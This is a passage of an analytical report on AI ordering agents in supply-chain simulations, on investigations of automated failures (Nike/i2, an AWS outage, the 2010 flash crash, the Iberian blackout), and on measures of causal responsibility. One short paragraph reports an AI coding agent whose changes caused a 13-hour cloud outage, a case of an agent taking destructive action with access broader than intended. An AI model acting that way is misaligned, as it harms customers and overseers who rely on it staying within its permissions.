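The usual bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues instead calculated the variance of each firm's order for a given week across repeated runs of the same game. They call the growth of this variance along the supply chain, over time, or both "agent bullwhip". In the Qwen-3 runs, the variance grew both along the chain and over time. The retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, and the differences at each firm tended to increase as the game went on.

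To separate the agents' part in this from that of customers, the researchers split the variance of an order q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Here D is the whole history of customer demand and E is an average. The first part is the variation that comes from demand. It is calculated by averaging the orders over many runs with the same demand history and measuring how much those averages vary between histories. The second part comes from the agents' decisions and is the variation between runs that share a demand history, averaged over all histories. Methods such as sharing sales data mainly reduce the first part.

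In one test, customers bought exactly 4 cases every week in every run, so demand caused none of the spread in orders. The orders still spread out, and the spread was again larger further up the chain and later in the game.

A simplified model in the paper helps explain why. Suppose each firm adds a small random error to its target every week. An error of one case raises this week's order by one and, once the target returns to normal, lowers the next order by one, so the variance of the orders is twice that of the errors. Each firm further up the chain then multiplies this variance by at least a factor Γ. The same Γ applies to variation in customer demand, and it is close to 1 if forecasts change slowly. With Γ = 1.1, four firms multiply demand variance by at least 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. But if each firm adds errors with a variance of 1, those errors alone give the factory's orders a variance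 of at least 2(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³), or about 9.3. A chain that amplifies customer demand only slightly can therefore still be unstable because of its own agents' decisions. The model lets orders fall below zero and treats the errors as independent, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for a particular chain.

### Votes, budgets and training

A common remedy for random answers is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100, but the runs still differed widely and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer made little difference.

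The researchers argue that the model has no sound ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects orders already on the way, and a hundred answers repeat the same poor reasoning. This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because a model that made exactly the same mistake every time would produce identical runs, so some randomness must remain after the vote. For example, if the model is almost evenly split between ordering 8 cases and 20, the winning answer could change from run to run. That one order changes the stock and backlog that the agents see in later weeks, and their overreactions then widen the gap between runs.

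The researchers got better results by capping what each agent could spend, so that an agent with empty shelves could not place an enormous order. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 39% for an older model, GPT-4o mini. In the 25-week game, a limit of twice total customer demand cut Qwen-3's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% of the mean to 12%.

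However, the researchers knew the total demand when they set that limit. A real firm has to estimate it, and a limit based on a low estimate would stop the agent from responding to a real surge in demand. A loose limit does little to steady orders. In another simulation, *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), firms could order at most 60 units at a time, about five times average demand, and their orders still swung widely.

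The largest improvement came from further training. The researchers had Qwen-3 play many games with random demand and compared the costs that followed each order with those that followed the same agent's order in the same week of other games. They then adjusted the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. All four agents shared one model, which learned from all four positions. On the standard game, its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and its highest from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell to 13% of the mean, and no order reached 100 cases.

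The researchers also trained four separate models, each on its own firm's costs alone, and the resulting chain did worse than the one without any training. They attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information. But in the most successful version of the shared training, the reward for each order was also based on that agent's own later costs, so the more important difference may be that one model learned from all four positions. Independent companies would have to pool their records to copy this approach, and they would then all depend on the same model, so a single flaw in it could lead to a common-cause failure across the chain.

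### Mixed abilities and partial information

Trading partners will buy different systems at different times. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested what happens when one firm has a better model than the rest. They placed GPT-5 in a chain of GPT-4.1 agents, and DeepSeek-R1 in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, and ran each arrangement 32 times for 20 periods. When the stronger agent was the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, its own costs fell but the total cost of the chain rose. A manager at that firm would see the upgrade as a success, because other companies bore the extra costs.

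Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as short-sighted and self-interested. The agents gave too little weight to the supply line in every arrangement, as Sterman's players had, which is evidence of short-sightedness. Their self-interest is less surprising, since each agent's assigned goal was to minimise its own cost. Contracts that reward a purchasing system only for its owner's savings could lead to the same self-interested behaviour.

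When every agent could see the stock and backlog of all the others, orders became steadier in every arrangement. In the chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, for instance, the median variance of orders fell from 18.7 to 11.1. Total cost was lowest when the agents shared information and all four firms used stronger models.

Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling their agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, but that data on stock and the supply line helped little and often made the swings worse. Adding five weeks of demand history helped GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. The two teams used different models and demand patterns, and one focused on cost and the other on the variance of orders, so it is hard to say which result is more general. A firm would need to test the exact data it plans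 to share.

Sharing everything is also unrealistic, because companies worry about leaks and do not fully trust one another. A companion study, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), let only two neighbouring firms share information. Orders became steadier, and the researchers judge the benefit comparable to that of full sharing, although they report no statistical test of this. When they replaced both sharing firms' agents in a weak chain with more capable models, the whole chain became about as steady as one made up entirely of a better model. By contrast, upgrading a single agent without sharing information can harm a chain. The experiments do not show how much of this difference comes from upgrading the second agent and how much from the sharing.

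### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer ones: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. In normal weather, every model's orders varied less on average than customer demand at all four firms, so the ordinary bullwhip effect was absent. The chains still cost 4% to 77% more than one using a simple order-up-to formula with a fixed target.

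The researchers then added a typhoon warning. On day 11, all four firms learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing on day 17. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. A three-day closure would hold up about 12 units, so the expected loss under the first warning was six units. The best formula tested added half the expected loss to the importer's target and left the other firms' targets unchanged. It saved about 8 cost units, compared with a total cost of about 593 for a whole run in normal weather.

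The language models mostly overreacted. Up to day 15, when the update pointed towards a closure, the Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains ordered 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 times as much extra stock as a formula that covered the full expected loss. The Terra chain ordered slightly less than the formula. The warning raised average costs in all four chains, by 17 units for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but the Opus and Sonnet chains did worse with the warning in all ten demand histories. On average, no chain gained from the warning even when the port closed.

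Retailers and wholesalers added to the trouble by stocking up too, although they did not buy through the port. In the Sonnet chain, this drained the importer's stock. The importer also kept placing extra orders while the port was closed, although those goods could only arrive after it reopened. The rush resembles the rationing that Lee and colleagues described, except that a forecast was enough to start it. It also resembles what happened at the data centres in Virginia, where many sites responded to one signal at the same time.

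Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and drew each decision only once, so they could not measure agent bullwhip. Amar repeated some games with the smaller new models GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The variance of orders at the top of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. Much of this came from batching. Luna ordered nothing in more than half of its decisions and then placed large orders, although the game charged no fee for ordering. In two Luna games with the same customer demand, the same supplier fire and no technical failures, the variance at the top of the chain was 8 times that of demand in one and 134 times in the other. Each game lasted only 12 periods and the study used only three demand histories, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gap between the two games shows that newer models, at least the small and cheap ones,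 are still unstable from run to run.

In the first round of the same study, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order for zero units. A firm with a similar default could run out of stock because of an interrupted connection, while its records showed that the agent had decided to buy nothing.

### From the game to real firms

A game with one product, four firms and no human checks cannot show how often AI ordering will go wrong in practice. Real buyers have several suppliers, can sometimes cancel an order, and may have a person who questions a sudden request for ten times the usual amount. But real chains also have more products, longer delays and more surprises. The simulations are better evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers held demand fixed and the differences still grew. They also show that runs can differ widely even when the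 average cost is low.

It is unclear whether a language model should choose routine order quantities. The fixed-target formula was cheaper than all four new models in normal weather, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. But the researchers had tuned it to a known, steady demand, which gave it an advantage in that test. In Amar's simulation, an order-up-to policy that kept updating its forecast also produced a strong bullwhip effect. For stable products, a firm could use a formula to set the quantity and a language model to read supplier messages or flag unusual events for a person.

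Field evidence for the ordinary bullwhip effect is mixed. In a 2007 study of US industry data, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt found that wholesale industries bought more unevenly than they sold, while retail and most manufacturing industries did not. Industries with strong seasonal demand tended to smooth their orders, perhaps because they could see the peak coming. The results suggest that the Beer Game exaggerates how common the effect is, although industry-wide data can hide swings at individual firms, since one firm's high week may cancel out another's low one.

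The evidence for agent bullwhip described here comes entirely from simulations. The effect is difficult to observe in a working company because nobody can see what the agent would have ordered if it had run a second time in the same week. Figures such as C.H. Robinson's gain in on-time pickup are averages, so they do not show whether the effect is present. A company could measure how much its own agent's orders vary for a single day by giving the agent that day's stock records a hundred times and comparing the orders, without sending any of them. To find out how that variation grows along the supply chain, the company would also need to simulate its suppliers' responses, and those suppliers may not want to reveal how their own systems place orders.

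## What investigators found when automated systems failed together

When many systems fail together, people often conclude that no single actor is responsible. This can mean that no one party's conduct was enough to cause the harm, or that nobody has to answer for it, and the first can be true even when the second is false. Four failures help test the conclusion: a shoe company's wrong orders, a stock market plunge, a cloud outage and a blackout. All four were failures of automation, not of modern AI, but in each the output of one program or machine became the input of another.

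### Nike and i2: a dispute without an inquiry

In 2000, Nike used software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes and turn the forecasts into factory orders. The software ordered thousands too many Air Garnett basketball shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, Nike made 5 million pairs of spring shoes for which it had no orders.

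In late February 2001, Nike warned that quarterly earnings would fall about 25% short of earlier forecasts (Nerney, 2001, *Downtrodden i2 Still A Winner*). It expected to lose up to $100 million in sales. Its profit for the quarter was $97 million. Baseline put that at least $48 million below forecast, which makes the shortfall closer to a third.

Nike said the software had not performed as expected. Executives at i2 blamed the way Nike had customised it. Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, reportedly asked analysts, "This is what we get for $400 million?", although that sum covered a wider overhaul of Nike's systems. Both companies declined to tell the Los Angeles Times exactly what had gone wrong.

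Both could have been right. A program that works in a standard installation can fail after being heavily customised, and blame then depends on who approved the changes, who tested them and who let the orders reach the factories unchecked. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* suggests the program was also a poor fit for Nike, which persuades retailers to commit to orders far in advance and so had little use for demand predictions based on past sales. In spring 2001 Nike stopped using i2's demand planner for short- and medium-range sneaker planning but kept it for clothing, which makes it harder to argue that the software simply didn't work.

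Nike lost the sales, and i2 lost investors' confidence. Neither company published a technical account, so outsiders cannot tell how much each was at fault. Any claim that no single actor was responsible would rest only on this lack of evidence.

### Amazon Web Services: several causes inside one firm

Many online services store their data in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the DNS entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, became empty.

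AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automated programs deleted the service's addresses. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly drew up new lists of working addresses, and several copies of another, the DNS Enactor, published them. On the night of the disruption, one Enactor fell far behind while a second published a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it published, so it replaced the new list with an old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old list, which removed every address. The programs could not repair the empty entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

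Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) calls the fault a latent race condition, a defect that stays hidden until independent programs act in the wrong order. AWS had run several Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, and this redundancy made the collision possible.

DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but the whole event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, so many servers needed to reconnect that they overloaded this system, and customers could not start new virtual machines for hours. Later, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and withdrew working capacity. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage affected most of the region's services.

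Banks, messaging apps and shops went offline. CyberCube, which models losses for insurers, estimated the insured cost at $38 million to $581 million. AWS apologised and switched off the Planner and Enactor programs worldwide until it could fix the defect. Its standard contracts offer credits towards later bills, not compensation for lost business, so customers and their insurers bore most of the cost.

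Nobody seriously disputed AWS's explanation, though only AWS had the records to check it. InfoQ reported a debate over whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. A customer that kept everything in Northern Virginia added to its own losses. But AWS alone was accountable for the outage, because it designed and ran every program in the chain of failures and could have changed any of them.

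AWS's accountability to its customers is limited. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any failure with broad and significant customer impact, and to keeping it available for at least five years. This meets the part of Bovens's definition of accountability that requires an actor to explain its conduct. Customers can judge the explanation and switch providers, but they cannot question the engineers or inspect the logs.

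### The flash crash: one large order and several kinds of fault

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered to close 348 points down. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September.

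The inquiry focused on E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded them between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, and one firm did nothing but sell from 2:32 to 2:51. This firm was a large investor that wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) described that sum as strangely small for the chaos that followed.

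The investor used a program that was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 a minute and needs about 83 minutes to finish. At 40,000 a minute, it sells 3,600 and needs about 21 minutes. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in many buyers who would hold the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

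At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. By then individual shares were also affected. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), officials found two liquidity crises, in which buyers disappeared first from the futures and then from some shares. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% above or below their earlier level. Investors whose trades fell just inside that limit had to accept the loss.

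CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, objected that the large order made up less than 9% of trading while it was active and that more than half of it went through as prices were rising. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the analyst Paul Zubulake, who read the official report as clearing high-frequency traders and said "there was no market manipulation".

However, someone had been manipulating the market that day. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, in order to mislead others. They said he had done so on many days, including 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served and a year of home confinement.

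Sarao's conviction does not show that he caused the crash. He had switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, while the large sell order was enough to cause it in that afternoon's conditions. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. These traders had not started the crash, but they made it worse. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found that trading had grown more one-sided for hours before the crash, which makes it riskier for firms to keep offering to buy.

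Most of these findings are compatible. The sell order could have triggered the crash even if the crash would not have become so deep without a fragile market and fast resale. The investor chose a program with no price limit, the trading firms used programs that passed contracts among themselves, and exchanges let orders execute at absurd prices. Several parties can therefore share fault for a crash with one trigger, though "fault" is arguable where no rule forbade the conduct. The SEC and an industry regulator responded in June 2010 with a trial of circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share after a sharp price move. Regulators never accused the large seller of wrongdoing. Sarao faced the heaviest personal consequences, although the trading data indicate that he played a small part in the crash at most.

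### The Iberian blackout: one event under several investigations

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The blackout also disrupted trains, traffic signals and telephones.

Excessive voltage caused the collapse. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. It rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung rhythmically in two episodes. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power.

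Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it just as the voltage was rising. At 12:32:57, protection equipment near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several regions within the next two seconds. Each loss left less generation absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. By 12:33:24, the last link to France had disconnected.

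Automatic schemes then cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation. The Spanish government's inquiry committee noted in June 2025 that cutting demand may even have raised the voltage, because it left the lines more lightly loaded.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from regulators and grid companies, led by two from countries the blackout had not affected. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the results, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and "not a single root cause". The panel also says it did not intend to assign liability. The right-hand column of this table is therefore inferred from who had the power to change each factor.

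| Contributing factor | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants did not adjust reactive power to the voltage | Authorities that set the grid rules |
| Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, at no cost to themselves | Plant owners, and authorities that could have set penalties |
| Staff had to connect reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand and ran out of time | Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator |
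| Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, a level at which some plants could already disconnect | Authorities that set the limits |
| Many plants' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs | Plant owners, and grid companies that could have checked |
| Rooftop solar systems switched themselves off | Equipment makers and authorities that set technical standards |

Red Eléctrica (2026) announced on the day of the final report that it "did not fail". It pointed to at least nine improper disconnections of generation, when the rules require a grid to survive the loss of any one element. It also cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which conventional plants absorbed more reactive power and the blackout did not happen. The simulations are good evidence that the plants' behaviour mattered. But the panel also found that larger reserves of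 reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and the company had unused reserves of its own, with only about 58% of its reactor capacity connected at 12:32. The company did not mention the reactors in its announcement, and it treated the panel's findings as clearing it, although the panel had declined to judge anyone.

The government committee was more critical of Red Eléctrica. The company had scheduled fewer plants that could control voltage than in the preceding weeks. One of them, in the south, became unavailable the afternoon before, and the company did not replace it. After the swings, it called on another plant, which needed an hour and a half to start. The committee also criticised the generators, because plants paid to control voltage had absorbed less reactive power than expected. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained in its own report that its daily calculations always assume that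 plants meet their obligations. Its schedule therefore left only a small margin for other companies' failures.

The large power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too little voltage control. Their association, AELEC, supplied its members' data for *Análisis de los acontecimientos que condujeron al cero eléctrico* (García, Riera and colleagues, 2025). Those members own about 45% of Spain's generating capacity and 78% of its distribution networks, so the data covered much of the grid, but it came from one side of the dispute.

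Some of the public argument concerned wind and solar plants, which add little inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency). The final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, found that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The renewable plants contributed to the blackout instead through the way the rules required them to handle reactive power.

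It is also uncertain how much of the danger anyone should have foreseen. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind. But the panel found the root causes so similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe that it began by amending two recommendations from the inquiry into that failure.

Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, decides who broke the rules. In April 2026 it told parliament that its March report contained only recommendations and that it would handle breaches in separate proceedings (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The first of these dates from 17 April (CNMC, 2026). A week later there were 35, including one against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" breach, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*. By December, Iberdrola and the operator of two nuclear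 plants also faced very serious cases, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

Consequences have been slow. In early December 2026, the CNMC was preparing to propose its first fines, for minor breaches with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). Naturgy, another large power company, faced 11 proceedings by July. It had passed customers' claims to its insurers and set no money aside (Economía Digital, *Naturgy se escuda en sus aseguradoras y no hace provisiones*, 2026).

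Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* reports the regulator's view that opening a case against a company does not imply that the company directly caused the blackout. Saying that "no single actor is responsible" conflates whether a company broke the rules with whether it caused the blackout. An owner can be held responsible for an illegal protection setting even if the grid would have collapsed without it. The CNMC is in an awkward position because it approves many of the grid's operating rules, and weak rules were among the causes.

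*Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC's inspections also found that some power stations in the plans for restarting the grid were unavailable when Red Eléctrica needed them. This problem was unrelated to the cause of the blackout. The regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but said nobody had ever fully tested the process. A company can thus share responsibility for how long a harm lasts even if it did not cause it.

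The investigators had trouble getting data. The government committee relied on voluntary cooperation and asked 67 organisations for permission to publish what they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission. The published report therefore leaves some names blank. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reported that the European panel could not establish why most of the early disconnections had occurred. Some were still unexplained in the final report because data were missing, according to pv magazine. Part of the uncertainty about responsibility therefore comes from poor records and confidentiality, and better measures of causal contribution could not supply the missing data.

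### Why few AI failures in industry are public

There is much less public evidence about AI failures in factories, grids and freight networks than about these four cases. In a related incident, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS tool customers use to track their cloud spending had gone down for 13 hours in December, after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer involved had broader access rights than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. As with Nike and i2, the fault could lie with both the tool and its user, because an agent can choose a destructive action that it should never have had permission to take. The incident affected a cloud service, not a physical process, so it is only indirect evidence about industrial AI.

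Companies have reasons to keep such failures private. A company that loses a batch may have no duty to report it, and an account of the fault could help a competitor or someone seeking compensation. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on press reports, which favour events that outsiders can see. They are more likely to include a robot that injures a visitor than an automated purchasing agent that orders too much steel.

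Even a company that wants to know whether AI contributed to a failure may lack the records to find out. The Spanish committee found that some electricity companies had no central store for their systems' activity logs, and others collected only part of what they needed. Investigators would also need records of a learned controller's version, inputs and commands at the time of a fault to show that it contributed. Without those records, they may well blame a valve or the person on shift. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that industrial AI rarely fails, and the same caution applies to the clean record reported at Yokkaichi.

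## Working out which decision caused the harm

An investigator can list everything that contributed to a failure and still not know which decision caused it. Courts and engineers often start with the but-for test, under which a decision caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, a worker's decision to leave a valve open is a but-for cause of a tank draining if the tank would have stayed full with the valve closed. The test works well when one thing went wrong, but it can fail when several parties did the same thing at once.

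### Five schedulers on one feeder

In an invented example, a feeder, the power line that supplies a district, can carry 100 MW. Homes and shops use 30 MW of that. Five firms each have an AI scheduler that moves flexible work, such as battery charging, to the cheapest hour of the night. One night all five pick the same hour and each adds 20 MW, which brings the load to 130 MW and overloads the feeder.

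If any one firm had stayed out, the load would still have been 110 MW, enough to cause the overload. Each firm can therefore truthfully say that its own decision was not a but-for cause, even though there would have been no overload without the five bookings together.

Now suppose there are only three firms and each adds 30 MW. The load reaches 120 MW, but it would have been 90 MW if any one of them had added nothing. Each decision is now a but-for cause, whereas none was before, even though the firms behaved the same way in both cases and the second overload is smaller.

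The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. Two safety systems that both order a shutdown would raise the same problem.

### Degrees of responsibility

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. The analyst takes some values as given, such as the 30 MW from homes and shops, and the equations determine the rest. For the feeder, let X₁ be 1 if the first firm books the cheap hour and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others. The load is then

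L = 30 + 20(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅)

and the feeder overloads if L is above 100. To find out what would have happened without the first firm, the analyst sets X₁ to 0, leaves everything else alone and recalculates. This step is called an intervention.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event rather than general patterns. Under their definition, a decision can be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it, as long as the harm would have depended on it had certain other things been different. The definition limits which changes the analyst can consider, to prevent them from inventing a link that was not there. In the feeder example, removing the second firm brings the load to 110 MW. The first firm's decision then matters, because its withdrawal would bring the load down to 90 MW. By the same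 reasoning, all five decisions are causes.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern quantified this idea as a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on a decision, that decision's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A decision that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has degree 1.

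The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives different numbers. The calculation adds the firms to the feeder one at a time, assigns the overload to the firm that pushes the load past 100 MW, and averages over every possible order. With five firms, the fourth to join always causes the overload. Each firm is fourth in a fifth of the orders, so each is assigned a fifth of the overload.

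| Measure | Five firms adding 20 MW each | Three firms adding 30 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | No firm | Every firm |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley share | 1/5 each | 1/3 each |

A firm that meets the but-for test could have prevented the overload alone. The other two firms could have prevented it as well, so meeting the test does not mean that one firm should pay for all of the harm. A firm that does not meet the test may still be responsible, as the five-firm case shows.

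The degree of 1/2 means that a firm could have prevented the harm only if one other firm had also stayed out. That is useful for prevention, because an agreement between any two of the five would have been enough. But the degrees cannot serve as shares of a repair bill, because they add up to 2.5 in one case and 3 in the other. They also fall as more firms join in. If ten firms had each added 20 MW, the load would have reached 230 MW, but each firm's degree would have dropped to 1/7.

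Shapley shares add up to 1, so they can divide a bill. The split is equal because the firms have equal roles in the model, but the model doesn't include whether a firm ignored a warning or had paid for guaranteed capacity.

All these numbers depend on what the analyst treats as background. Without the 30 MW used by homes and shops, the total load would have been the five schedulers' 100 MW, which the feeder can carry. If the model includes that 30 MW as a possible cause, it becomes a but-for cause with degree 1, twice the degree of any firm. Its Shapley share is 1/3, and each firm's falls to 2/15. Few people would hold households responsible for using their usual electricity, but that judgement comes from ideas about who was entitled to the capacity, and the equations do not include those ideas.

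The degree of responsibility also depends on how detailed the model is. Chockler and Halpern show that Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2 in a model containing only the two throws and the bottle. Billy's degree falls to 0 if the model also includes which rock hit the bottle. To build the more detailed model for two shutdown systems, an investigator would need accurate time stamps.

### What the actor knew

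The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the actor believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the actor thought possible, weighted by how likely the actor thought each one was:

degree of blame = sum over situations s of P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

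Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. Nobody knows who has it. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the first firm on the feeder thought there was a 10% chance that all four others would book the same hour, a 20% chance that exactly three would, and a 70% chance that fewer would. If all four do, its decision has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If exactly three do, the load is 110 MW and the firm could prevent the overload alone, so the degree is 1. If fewer do, there is no overload and the degree is 0. The firm's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.25.

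If the grid company had warned the firm that the other four had all booked, the figure would rise to 1/2. A firm that never opened the warning might still claim the lower figure. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing its published side effects. A lawyer could argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so the court has to choose which set to use.

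Under this measure, a firm that was certain three others would book has a degree of blame of 1, while a firm that was certain four would book has only 1/2. Knowing that the hour would be more crowded halves the blame, which is hard to accept as a judgement of conduct. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measures leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the actor, so neither number is enough to settle moral responsibility.

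### Schedulers that react to each other

So far, we have assumed that the other firms change nothing when one withdraws. Real schedulers might react, because a withdrawal could change the price and lead another firm's software to move its work. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied groups of agents that respond to what they observe. One difficulty is that even if we know how often an agent responds in a certain way, we may not know what it would have done on a particular occasion.

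Suppose records show that the second firm books the cheap hour on half of all nights, whether or not the first firm does. Its software might toss a hidden coin each night and book on heads but not on tails. Or it might book on heads only if the first firm books, and on tails only if the first firm doesn't. Both explanations fit the records. Both firms booked on the night of the overload, so under either explanation the coin must have come up heads. If the first firm had withdrawn, the first explanation implies that the second firm would still have booked, leaving 110 MW on the feeder. The second explanation implies that the second firm would have stayed out too, leaving 90 MW, which makes the first firm's decision a but-for cause of the overload.

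Triantafyllou and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a class of models that rules out some of the stranger explanations. They tested several definitions of cause on simulated rounds of a card game called Goofspiel and found that the standard definitions often did not account for how one player's move depended on earlier moves. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated them. A card game is far simpler than an electricity market, so disputes about industrial agents could depend just as much on the choice of definition.

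They also wanted to stop an agent from lowering its degree by spreading a decision over more actions. In the three-firm example, a firm could split its 30 MW into three 10 MW jobs. Cancelling one job would leave the load at 110 MW, so each job would have degree 1/2, although the firm still has degree 1. An investigator should therefore calculate the degree for each firm, not for each software agent.

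### Tests on neural controllers

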